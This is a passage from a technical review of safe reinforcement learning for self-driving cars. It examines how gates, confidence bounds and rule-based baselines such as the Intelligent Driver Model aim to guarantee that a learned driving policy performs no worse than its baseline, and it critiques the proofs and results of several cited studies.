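States missing from the training data cause a different failure. Suppose a network learns the value of accelerating at motorway speed from examples with gaps of 40, 30 and 20 metres. The values are 50, 52 and 54, increasing because shorter gaps meant faster progress. If the network extrapolates linearly, it predicts 57 at a gap of 5 metres, where accelerating causes a crash worth −100. If its estimate for braking is 50, the gate selects accelerating. The bound's ε must be at least as large as the error in any state, so this error of 157 would require a margin of 314, twice the error.

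*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such errors spread. Estimates for actions that are rare in the data are extrapolated, and learning then uses them to update the estimates for earlier states. Training towards the baseline's values limits the spread because the updates use only estimates for baseline actions, which appear in recordings of the baseline. The estimate for the learned action can still be wrong, because that action may never have been recorded in that state.

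### Return and collisions

The guaranteed floor applies to expected return, which can be higher for the more dangerous driver if the crash penalty is too small. Suppose the baseline earns 80 per trip before crash penalties and crashes once in 10,000 trips, while a faster learned policy earns 90 and crashes once in 100. With a crash penalty of 500, the learned policy has the higher average return, 85 against 79.95. The baseline has the higher return only when the penalty exceeds about 1,010.

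The floor does limit collisions indirectly. If C is the crash penalty, G_b is what the baseline earns before crash costs, and no trip can earn more than G_max, then the combined system's crash probability can exceed the baseline's by at most

(G_max − G_b) / C.

With G_max = 100 and a penalty of 500, that allows four extra crashes per hundred trips. A penalty of a million allows one in 50,000. (With discounting, later crashes count for less in this sum.)

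Raising the penalty C helps only if the value estimates stay accurate. When γ is 0.99, estimation error can add as much as 200ε to the numerator, and ε tends to grow with the penalty because the network has to predict larger numbers. An error of 1% of C can add 2 to the limit on a probability, which makes the limit meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The reward may also leave out important distinctions. Zhou and colleagues give a reward of zero both for a collision and for getting stuck. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or passing other cars. A policy can meet a floor on a return that includes these added rewards by collecting more of them while driving worse.

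A more direct remedy is to apply the theorem twice, since it holds for any reward. One set of action values measures the ordinary return, and another counts only collisions. If the controller uses the learned action only when it is no worse than IDM's action on both measures, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as IDM on each. The collision values are harder to estimate because crashes are rare in most driving data.

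### Adopting a new policy only with confidence

Engineers can also test a whole policy before it drives, instead of testing each action. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set a minimum return, such as the existing policy's measured average, and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm proposes a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

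The new policy does not have to drive for this test. The algorithm takes recorded drives and multiplies each one's return by a weight, the product over all steps of

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Drives that the new policy would have made more often count for more, and the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of its return, provided the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

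These weights become unmanageable on long drives. At ten decisions a second, the weight for a one-minute drive is the product of 600 factors, and if each is 1.05, the weight is about five trillion. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a finding that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the length of the task. Running the new policy directly in a simulator avoids the problem, but the confidence bound then applies only to simulated traffic.

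Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and the rest to test it once. Testing two candidates on the same data could double the chance of a wrong acceptance. They compared three ways of calculating the bound on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. A bound that makes no false assumptions needed 900 recorded drives to find an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is only approximately valid but found improvements with as few as 50 drives. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted on this task were accepted wrongly, compared with the permitted 5%.

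Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one wrong acceptance at 2δ over any number of rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the bound at 5% over 20 software updates, a carmaker would have to test each one at δ = 0.25%.

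*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applied the method to driving. A candidate replaces the current policy if its bootstrapped lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and it then becomes the standard for the next candidate. One wrong acceptance therefore lowers the floor for every later test, which would not happen if the IDM remained the fixed reference. The rule also does not account for uncertainty in the current policy's estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does so by putting the confidence bound on the difference between the two policies. Its learned policy may also abstain in individual cases, leaving the decision to the baseline.

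Averaging over a few hundred drives cannot reveal rare crashes. If a policy completes 900 drives without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as 1 in 300, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also assumes, as Thomas and colleagues state, that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, combines the statistical approach with a decision in each state. It counts how often each action appears in the data for that state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the more frequent actions has the highest estimated value. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where ζ depends on the threshold.

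The threshold needed for a useful ζ is enormous. Earlier theory, which SPIBB extends, requires a count of

8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

where V_max is the largest possible return, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Dividing speed, gap and closing speed into ten bands each gives 1,000 states. With five possible accelerations, γ = 0.99, δ = 5% and a permitted loss of a tenth of V_max, each action would have to appear about 5.6 billion times in each state. At ten records a second, that is 18 years of driving for every combination. SPIBB no longer needs every combination to reach the threshold, but its own bound requires a threshold at least as high.

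Researchers therefore use much smaller thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10. On a grid of 25 squares, like the one Laroche and colleagues used, the formula then permits a loss of more than a hundred times the largest possible return. The case for SPIBB at such thresholds is experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests on 100,000 random datasets, and SPIBB did better than the alternatives on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that may also drop rarely recorded baseline actions was even safer in the experiments, although it has no guarantee.

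*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) is an attempt to reduce the data needed by using known structure in the environment. Car following looks well suited to this because the ego car's motion is largely known, so only the other drivers' behaviour has to be learned from data.

The IDM is also a problematic baseline because it always gives the same acceleration in the same state. Recordings of it show only one action per state, so SPIBB would return the IDM unchanged, and the weighting method of Thomas and colleagues would underestimate any policy that acts differently. Both methods need data from human drivers or from an IDM with some randomness added.

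Neither method makes the baseline safe. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen point out that "safety" in SPIBB means only approximate improvement in return over a policy the user assumes is safe. Satija, Thomas and colleagues had already added safety constraints to the method in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021). Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which forbids actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. They use the data to estimate a range for each transition probability, calculate the risk under the worst values in those ranges, and apply the shield to the baseline as well. The user has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

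They tested the shield on four small benchmark problems, with 1,000 runs each. It helped most when data were scarce. In the largest, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run.

The shield applies its risk limit separately in each state, and it calculates an action's risk as if the safest possible policy took over afterwards. The car actually follows a different policy, which may take another permitted risk at the next step. With a limit of 1%, a car that took a new 1% chance of crashing at each of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of crashing overall.

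## Handing control to the learned policy only when it should beat the baseline

Nobody knows the true action values in traffic, so a gate needs a rule for how certain its estimates must be. Much of the research on such rules for driving comes from a group around Zhong Cao and Diange Yang at Tsinghua University. Their early gates applied a statistical test to recorded drives, and a later one compared the outputs of several neural networks.

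### Confidence from recorded drives

A gate can be based on uncertainty alone. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble of networks on simulated highway driving. When the networks disagreed too much about an action, the car took one classed as safe instead. This detects situations far from the training data, but a policy can have low uncertainty in a familiar situation and still drive worse than the baseline.

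The 2021 gate of Cao and colleagues therefore also considers how the baseline is doing, and opens only when the rule-based policy seems to be in difficulty. They measure confidence in the learned policy with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, better known as the central limit theorem. It concerns the average of n independent samples with variance σ². For large n, this average is approximately normally distributed around the true mean, with variance σ²/n. If the records contain outcomes for both actions in similar situations, the confidence that the learned action is better is roughly

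Φ( (x̄_l − x̄_b) / √(σ_l²/n_l + σ_b²/n_b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, x̄ an average outcome, and l and b stand for the learned and baseline actions.

Suppose the baseline action succeeded in 70 of 100 recorded cases and the learned action in 80% of its cases. The confidence that the learned action is better is 71% with five records of that action, 86% with 25, and 95% with 100. A policy with little training can thus take over in the few situations where it has enough successful records, which was the purpose of the design.

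The approximation is unreliable when records are few and failures are rare. If the learned action succeeded in all five recorded cases, its measured variance is zero and the formula gives a confidence above 99.99%, but five successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 45%. Such a gate must therefore also require a minimum number of records.

Cao and colleagues tested their combined policy in a simulated two-lane roundabout, where it did better than either policy alone. A follow-up by Cao, Xu and colleagues, *Trustworthy safety improvement for autonomous driving using reinforcement learning* (2022), used the same theorem to estimate uncertainty, according to Zhou and colleagues.

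The 2023 dynamic version, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, claims that more training never worsens performance. The car learns from data it collects while driving, without a long training phase beforehand, and the gate uses what the team calls the "worst confidence value". Such a pessimistic estimate is low while data are scarce and rises as they accumulate, so the learned policy would take over gradually. In simulation and on an experimental vehicle, the system matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage.

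The team also ran it on vehicles at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* quotes Yang as saying that large-scale tests on open roads were still to come, and gives no mileage or crash figures. The demonstration is good evidence that such a gate can run on a real car, but it can't show that the crash rate is low.

The 2021 paper describes its baseline as a rule-based policy, and the 2023 paper describes its baseline as the default self-driving policy. The IDM with MOBIL would fit either description. The confidence test is the same for any baseline, but the choice of baseline affects how much the learned policy can improve on it, and so how small a difference the test has to detect.

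### Ten networks and a vote

A car in traffic almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so there are soon too few matching records to average. Zhou and colleagues' method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning, uses ten value networks to generalize from similar situations. The task is to turn left at a T-junction without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The ego car has to find a gap between other cars, which use CARLA's own driving model with randomized settings.

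The ego car chooses one of eight planned trajectories ten times a second. Seven last six seconds and end at different speeds, up to 30 km/h, and different positions across the lane. The eighth brakes to a stop. The baseline, a lattice planner, chooses from the same eight. It predicts how the other cars will move, for instance by assuming they continue straight at constant speed, and discards every trajectory that would hit one of them. It then takes the remaining trajectory with the best mix of comfort, speed and closeness to the route, or brakes if none remains. The IDM could not have done this alone because it responds only to a car ahead, not to crossing traffic.

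The ten networks have the same structure but start from different random weights. Each recorded experience has a bootstrap mask, ten zeros and ones that determine which networks train on it. Each entry is 1 with probability 0.8, so an experience reaches eight networks on average. The networks' estimates should converge where data are plentiful, but the different starting weights and training data should keep them scattered where data are scarce.

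During training the car at first takes only the baseline's action in each situation, until the networks roughly agree on its value. Only then does it try alternatives. The networks learn towards the target

r + γQ(s′, b(s′)),

where ordinary Q-learning would use the highest-valued next action instead of the baseline's. Zhou and colleagues justify the choice by the stability of training, but it also yields the action values that the policy improvement theorem requires.

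On the road, the gate then works as follows:

1. For each trajectory, count how many of the ten networks value it above the baseline's choice. The trajectory with the most votes is the learned action.
2. Check that the average of the ten estimates is at least as high for the learned action as for the baseline's.
3. Check that the share of votes for the learned action exceeds a set threshold.
4. Check that training has used both actions, in this situation, at least a set number of times.
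5. Execute the learned action if it passes all three checks, and otherwise the baseline's.

The winning alternative's vote count is weaker evidence than it appears, because the alternative was chosen for having the most votes. Suppose all seven alternatives are slightly worse than the baseline's choice, and the networks' errors are so large that each vote is close to a coin toss. A given alternative then has a 17% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. If the votes on different alternatives were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one alternative got that many. The true figure is lower because all the votes involve the same estimate for the baseline's action, but it is still well above 17%.

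The training count can also be misleadingly high. It records how often the networks trained on a combination of situation and action, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a single data point can be used many times. Their training method replays dangerous cases more often than others, so one lucky escape could pass a threshold of 80 after 80 replays, although it is still one observation. Counting separate drives would avoid this.

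Three test cases, chosen because their true values were known, show how well the variance of the estimates across the networks reflects the amount of data. The variance was 0.005 for a case with 431 rounds of training, 0.013 for one with 38 and 0.017 for one with none. It rises as training decreases, as it should, but the last two values are close together. A gate that relied on variance alone would have trouble telling a case with little data from a new one, which is a good reason to keep the count as well.

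### The left-turn test

The learner collected more than 300,000 frames of driving. At intervals, Zhou and colleagues tested the current policy on 1,000 attempts at the turn, with and without the gate. With the gate, the success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training and was always above the baseline. Without the gate, the learned policy did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 steps and levelled off after about 200,000.

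With 1,000 attempts, the sampling uncertainty is about three percentage points for the first figure and less than one and a half for the last, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. Early training tests the floor better than later training, because the policy was still poor and the gate had to reject most of its proposals, which it evidently did. But training and testing used the same junction. Although random traffic made individual situations new, the results don't show how the gate would handle a different road layout or drivers who behave unlike CARLA's.

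Gating is also easier when the baseline fails one attempt in three, because many alternatives will be clearly better. It would be much harder with an IDM car that crashes once in 10,000 drives. A learned policy that halved that crash rate would raise the probability of success by only 0.00005, far less than the standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.13 that correspond to the variances above.

The threshold on votes had little effect below 0.4, where the other checks mostly determined when the learned policy took control. Above 0.4, the learned policy drove less often and the success rate fell. At 1, the baseline always drives, because the share of votes would have to exceed 100% for the learned policy to take over. These tests used the fully trained policy, for which caution helps least. A strict threshold might perform better with a policy trained for only 50,000 steps.

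A threshold as low as 0.4 worked well, which is odd because it can admit an action that most networks rate below the baseline's. Such an action must still have a higher average rating than the baseline's, so a few networks must rate it much higher. Moderate thresholds on training counts improved results, but success began to fall when the threshold exceeded about 80.

### Crashes and stalls with the same score

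In this experiment, a completed turn earns 1, while a collision and a stall both earn 0, so a gate based on action values cannot distinguish a collision from a stall. With these rewards, an action's value is the probability that the baseline would go on to complete the turn after that action, discounted by 0.5% for every tenth of a second until it does.

Discounting makes this worse. A two-second delay is 20 steps, which reduces the value of a reward to 0.995²⁰, or 0.905, of what it was. Suppose waiting for the next gap is certain to succeed, while pulling out now saves two seconds but causes a crash 9% of the time. Pulling out has the higher value, so a gate with perfect estimates would allow it. The theorem still holds, but the return it applies to is not an acceptable measure of safe driving.

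The success rate combines crashes and stalls in the same way. Zhou and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the car collides or gets stuck, which they define as stopping for five seconds. A 94.8% success rate means 52 failures in 1,000 attempts, so the crash rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.2%. If the initial 328 failures were 300 stalls and 28 crashes, and the final 52 were all crashes, the crash rate would have nearly doubled while the success rate rose by 28 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but a baseline that brakes whenever no trajectory looks free is more likely to get stuck than to crash.

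Either remedy described earlier, a large collision penalty or a second set of action values based only on collisions, would let the gate distinguish the two outcomes.

### A learned policy as the fallback

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of gate with a different fallback. Its method, C-HAC, first trains the fallback policy from human corrections. A person watches the car in the MetaDrive simulator and takes over with a steering wheel when necessary. The network learns to value the person's actions at +1 and the actions they overrode at −1. This stage takes 50,000 steps, or about an hour, and the person drives for 15,000 of them. A copy of the fallback policy then continues learning from ordinary rewards for another 950,000 steps, and the gate selects which of the two policies drives.

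A single network supplies the gate with a predicted return Q and a standard deviation σ for each policy's action. The confidence that the self-taught action is better is

Φ( (Q_r − Q_g) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²) )

with r for the self-taught policy and g for the human-guided one. The gate opens when this exceeds 0.85.

| MetaDrive test | Average return | Success rate | Collision cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
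| Human-guided policy, before the second stage | 353 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| C-HAC | 393 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| DSAC (lowest collision cost among the methods using reinforcement learning alone) | 349 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The trained system beats its fallback on every measure, including safety, and the difference in collision cost between the two is large compared with the spread between runs. It averaged 176 collisions during training, against about 7,400 for DSAC, the method it builds on.

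The formula resembles the one for recorded drives, but here σ is the spread of the returns themselves, including random variation in traffic. In the earlier test, σ²/n measured uncertainty about an average and shrank as data accumulated. If long experience shows that the self-taught action earns 390 on average and the human-guided one 350, and individual drives vary by 50 around both, the confidence is 71%. That is too low to hand over control, even though the self-taught action is known to be better. Handing over control when the learned policy is worse is more dangerous. This can happen in a situation unlike any in the training data, where a single network may predict a high return with a small spread and there is no second network to compare it with.

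Li and colleagues also state a theorem that the combined system's return J_π is bounded by

J_π ≥ J_g − (1 − β) · √2 · σ_max · Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

where J_g is the fallback's return, β a weighted rate of intervention, σ_max an upper limit on the spread of returns, and δ = 0.15. But Φ⁻¹(0.15) is about −1.04, so the subtracted term is negative and the formula promises an improvement over the fallback. The promised improvement grows with σ_max. Since any sufficiently large number is a valid upper limit, the theorem would guarantee an improvement of any size, which can't be right. The error is that the proof takes an inequality that describes the moments when the gate is closed and applies it to the moments when it is open.

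The gate opens only when Q_r is greater than Q_g. If both are values under the fallback policy, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the gated controller performs at least as well as the fallback. C-HAC's network learns the fallback's values in the first stage but switches to the self-taught policy's values in the second, when the gate is in use, so the guarantee does not apply. This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of overtaking a lorry.

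The team's comparison suggests that the floor did not hold during training. Performance fell by 70% when the second stage began without a gate, and by 50% with a gate that compared only average returns. With the full gate, which added a confidence threshold, it fell by 20% and later recovered. The threshold helped, but if the test drives used the gate, a floor at the fallback's level would have prevented any drop.

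Li and colleagues also trained the system on a small driverless vehicle on the campus of Tianjin University, for 100,000 steps with a person ready to take over. The vehicle completed its training route and, on a second route, passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. The researchers do not report how many runs it made or how often anyone had to intervene.

Human guidance lets the fallback handle junctions and roundabouts, for which the IDM has no rules, but an engineer can no longer work out on paper what the fallback will do. Because both policies are neural networks and one began as a copy of the other, they are likely to fail in the same unfamiliar situations. An IDM fallback also has faults, but they do not come from gaps in the training data.

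### Switching too often

A gate that chooses a controller ten times a second can switch controllers just as often. If the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the IDM outputs a deceleration of 2 m/s², each switch changes the acceleration by 3 m/s² in 0.1 s, a jerk of 30 m/s³. A reward that includes comfort penalizes these switches, but the left-turn reward did not include it and so gave the gate no incentive to avoid them.

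Zhou and colleagues use the planner to smooth changes in acceleration. Every new trajectory starts from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one, so a change of plan between steps barely disturbs the car. The IDM outputs an acceleration directly, without this smoothing. Limiting jerk would smooth the output but also slow down emergency braking. With a limit of 10 m/s³, going from 1 m/s² of acceleration to 8 m/s² of braking takes 0.9 seconds and lengthens the stop from 20 m/s by about ten metres, so the controller would have to lift the limit in emergencies.

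Frequent switching can also prevent manoeuvres from being completed. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem during training. Its learner controls acceleration at CARLA junctions without traffic lights, with help from CARLA's built-in rule-based driver, which knows the exact state of all other vehicles. Like the IDM teacher of Huang and colleagues, this expert is absent after training.

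The expert takes over when either of two measures is high compared with its recent values: the disagreement between the networks, or the spread among the worse outcomes they predict for the chosen action. The expert then drives for a fixed number of steps (the commitment), after which the learner must drive alone for a fixed number of steps (the cooldown). The expert can drive for up to half of all training steps.

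| Steps of commitment and cooldown | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Advice given one step at a time was no better than no advice. Giving five steps at a time raised success by six to eight points over single steps, and a second version that measured disagreement differently gained eight and ten points. Each result comes from three training runs with standard deviations of around five points, so the ranking among the longer settings is unreliable. The benefit of more than one step is more credible because it appeared in all four comparisons. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that correcting a single step of a lane change does not expose the learner to the whole manoeuvre.

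Success fell to 0.64 and 0.47 when the expert could drive for up to 75% of training, which was worse than training with no expert. Letting the learner end the expert's control early raised success to 0.72 and 0.59. The rule estimates the probability that the learner's action is better than the expert's and returns control when this probability exceeds a threshold that shrinks at every step. If the threshold starts at 0.9 and decays by 10% per step, it drops below one half after six steps, and the learner can then regain control even if its action looks worse. That may be useful in training, where the learner can learn from its mistakes, but in a car on the road it would remove the safety floor.

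Minimum control periods are also useful on the road, as long as they apply only to the baseline. The policy improvement theorem permits the baseline's action at every step, so keeping the baseline in control for an extra half second never lowers the floor. Committing to the learned policy for half a second, or five steps, lowers it unless the gate has evaluated those steps as a unit. A sensible gate would therefore switch to the baseline immediately and return control to the learned policy only after a delay.

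Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a simple gate on the finished policy. The car brakes to a stop whenever the predicted spread of bad outcomes exceeds the 90th percentile of validation-set values. The success rate rose from 0.74 to 0.76 in dense traffic and from 0.61 to 0.67 in the densest traffic, even though timeouts counted as failures. Because the threshold is a percentile, about one step in ten exceeds it in traffic like that of the validation set, however safe the policy has become. Stopping is also a poor fallback on a motorway.

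### Handing over too late

Zhou and colleagues describe one drive in which the gate probably prevented a collision. At the start, the networks agree well enough for the learned policy to drive into the junction. After 0.2 seconds, the car is in a situation with no training data, and the variance across the networks has almost quadrupled. The learned policy would accelerate to more than 5 m/s towards a car turning left. The gate hands control to the baseline, which brakes almost to a standstill. After 0.6 seconds, the learned policy takes over again and completes the turn.

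The rescue worked because the car was slow. Braking at 5 m/s² from 5 m/s stops a car in 2.5 metres. But the gate had allowed the action that led into the unfamiliar situation, because it checks training counts only for the current state, not those that may follow.

If the gate had exact action values, it would reject actions that lead to positions the baseline cannot recover from, because an action's value under the baseline already includes that risk. In practice, these are the values a learner is least likely to estimate well if it gathers experience mainly by following the baseline, because it will have little data on how the baseline performs from positions the baseline would never reach by itself.

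A learned policy might close to ten metres behind another car at 30 m/s and then hand over to the IDM. With the settings from the earlier worked case, the IDM's desired gap is 47 metres, and its formula gives a braking rate of more than 30 m/s². The car then brakes at its physical limit of 8 m/s², even if the car ahead is holding a steady speed.

If the leader is braking at 8 m/s², the ten metres are enough only if the ego car starts braking within a third of a second of the leader. If worn tyres limit the ego car to 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop and the leader needs 56, so they collide even if both start braking at the same moment. To prevent that collision, a gate would have had to reject the learned action several seconds earlier, when the gap was still long enough for the IDM to stop the car.

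## Training with the Intelligent Driver Model as a second teacher

A gate needs the IDM in the car, ready to take over within a tenth of a second. The IDM can instead serve as a teacher during training and then be removed, in the hope that the finished policy drives at least as well without it. The main example is physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), which Huang and colleagues tested in MetaDrive. It builds on existing training in which a person watches the learner drive and takes over when something goes wrong. That training works less well when the person drives badly, so the team added the IDM with MOBIL as a second teacher.

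### What happens in a takeover

The learner controls throttle and steering. It observes the ego car's motion, the route ahead and 240 distance readings with a range of 50 metres. Who drives depends on the person:

- As long as the person does nothing, the car executes the learner's action.
- When the person takes over, an ensemble of value networks compares the person's action with the one IDM-MOBIL would take. The car executes the person's action if its average estimated value is higher by at least 0.5, and otherwise IDM-MOBIL's.

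The reward includes one point per metre of progress, so the margin of 0.5 is worth half a metre.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a roadblock. When the person takes over and steers left around it, the networks rate that action above IDM-MOBIL's. If the person then drifts towards the edge of the road, the networks rate IDM-MOBIL's action higher and the car follows it.

IDM-MOBIL acts only during takeovers. If the person has stopped paying attention, nobody takes over to correct the learner's mistakes. The team names distraction and fatigue among its reasons for adding the IDM, but the design protects only against bad driving by the person during a takeover.

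The value networks learn their estimates in a warm-up before the main training. A person drives for 10,000 steps, and the networks train on the recording towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the driver's next action plus random noise. A previously trained policy can replace the person. In both cases, the networks estimate the return if the warm-up driver, not the IDM, continues after the action.

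### Learning from corrections

The learner itself receives no reward. At each takeover, training raises the estimated value of the action the car executed and lowers the estimated value of the action the learner proposed. Ordinary value learning, with the reward set to zero, then spreads these values to earlier states. Another term encourages the learner to keep trying varied actions.

The learner also receives a penalty at the first step of every takeover, so that it learns to need fewer of them. The penalty is one minus the cosine similarity between the learner's action and the executed one. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the learner brakes at 10% and the teacher at 100%, both steering straight ahead, the similarity is 1 and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore does nothing to discourage braking too gently, although the learner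 can still learn from the lowered value of its own action.

The networks that choose between the teachers need a reward, the r in their training target, even though Huang and colleagues call the method reward-free. The MetaDrive reward has no penalty for collisions, so the networks can learn that a crash is bad only to the extent that it reduces later progress.

### The theorem behind the floor

The claimed floor rests on Theorem 3, which states that a driver who always executes the better of the two teachers' actions has an expected return equal to that of the better teacher. If so, the driver's expected return could never fall below that of IDM-MOBIL.

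The equality is wrong. Suppose the person earns 10 in the first half of a drive and 4 in the second, while IDM-MOBIL earns 6 and 8. Each earns 14 alone, but switching from the person to IDM-MOBIL halfway earns 18. The proof, by induction on the number of decisions left, derives only "at least" where the next step needs "equal". Replacing "equal" with "at least" throughout fixes the proof and still gives a floor.

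But the repaired proof assumes that the selector is given what the combined driver would earn after each action, whereas the networks estimate what the warm-up driver would earn. Suppose IDM-MOBIL would earn 6 in the right-hand lane by following patiently. The person tends to tailgate there and earns only 3, but earns 5 in the left-hand lane. Networks trained on the person's driving correctly estimate 3 for the right-hand lane and 5 for the left. The car therefore goes left, where it earns 5 if IDM-MOBIL can't improve on the person's driving. That is less than the 6 IDM-MOBIL would have earned alone, even though every estimate was exact.

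If values of this kind were exact, the policy improvement theorem would instead guarantee performance at least as good as the warm-up driver's. The margin of 0.5 would weaken this guarantee by up to 0.5/(1 − γ), or 50 points at the learner's γ of 0.99. The guarantee also requires the person to keep driving as they did in the warm-up. It is meant to cover a tired driver, but both available actions may then be worse than the one the warm-up driver would have chosen, so it no longer holds.

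*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) contains a sound version of the idea. The method starts from each teacher's value function, which is the return if that teacher keeps driving. In every state it takes the highest of these values, then chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The resulting policy does at least as well as every teacher. In the example, the right-hand lane would count as 6 and the car would take it. Barreto and colleagues' result on combining several policies has the same basis.

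The difficulty is obtaining the values. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) and *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) treat teachers as black boxes whose value functions the learner has to estimate. Estimating a person's value function takes a lot of their time, because they would have to drive on from many states. Estimating the IDM's is much easier, because a simulator can run the formula from any state as often as necessary. PE-RLHF could therefore add a second ensemble trained on IDM drives without any more work from the person.

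Even a correct theorem about the teachers would not cover the finished policy, which drives without them. Huang and colleagues derive a separate limit on how far the learner's return can differ from that of the mixed driver seen in training:

β · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

where β is a weighted rate of intervention, R_max the largest reward in one step and D the average difference between the learner's and the teacher's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the arrival bonus of 20 as R_max, an intervention rate of 1% and a difference of 0.1, the limit is 200 points. That is almost the whole average return of IDM-MOBIL.

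The team also assumes that a floor on return is a floor on safety, citing earlier work by Cao and colleagues that uses expected return to measure driving safety. This assumption does not hold if the return has no collision penalty.

### The MetaDrive results

The method may still work in practice. Huang and colleagues trained on 50 simulated scenes and tested on 50 others, with nobody intervening in the tests. The scenes had three-lane roads with junctions and roundabouts, random traffic, broken-down vehicles and traffic cones. The professional mentors had practised in the simulator for at least 20 hours, and the amateurs for less than one.

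| Driver | Average return | Success rate | Safety violations per episode | Distance (m) | Violations per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-MOBIL alone | 206 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 109 | 0.45 |
| PE-RLHF, professional mentor | 391 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 177 | 0.27 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur mentor | 376 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 176 | 0.44 |
| PE-RLHF with MOBIL only | 368 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 159 | 0.46 |
| PE-RLHF with IDM only | 349 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 150 | 0.65 |
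| PE-RLHF with neither | 303 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 138 | 1.07 |

The last column divides average violations by average distance. Every version in the table scores far above IDM-MOBIL on return and success. Training with a professional mentor took 30,000 steps, or about an hour, and produced 17 violations in total. A standard reinforcement-learning method, soft actor-critic with extra reward for guidance, took a million steps and produced about 1,130 violations.

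In Huang and colleagues' figures, only the full version with a professional mentor had fewer violations per episode than IDM-MOBIL alone, although they write that all the variants with different physics models did. The difference was 0.02, which could easily be chance, since IDM-MOBIL's figure has a standard deviation of 0.08. On the project website, they nevertheless describe the full version's 0.47 as significantly better than IDM-MOBIL.

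The amateur's result matters most because the IDM was meant to protect against poor teaching. Early in training, the networks selected the amateur's action in roughly 60 to 70% of takeover decisions. By about 25,000 steps, that share had fallen almost to zero, so nearly all corrections came from IDM-MOBIL. The team attributes the fall to tired or inconsistent driving by the amateur. Takeovers may also have become concentrated in situations where the networks select IDM-MOBIL. The finished policy still had about 57% more violations per episode than IDM-MOBIL.

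However, counting violations per episode makes a car that gets stuck look better than it is, as happened with the behaviour-cloning car. Per 100 metres, the amateur-taught policy has about as many violations as IDM-MOBIL, and the professional-taught policy has about 40% fewer. The versions with only one of the two models still have more violations than IDM-MOBIL or about the same number.

These rates are rough, because IDM-MOBIL's average distance has a standard deviation of 55 metres and the reported distances don't fit the returns. Under the stated formula, a drive earns one point per metre, at most 0.1 per step for speed, and 20 for arriving. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a 177-metre drive could earn at most 297 points, but the reported return is 391. Dividing violations by return instead of distance still gives the same order, with 0.24 violations per 100 points for IDM-MOBIL, 0.20 for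 the amateur-taught policy and 0.12 for the professional-taught one.

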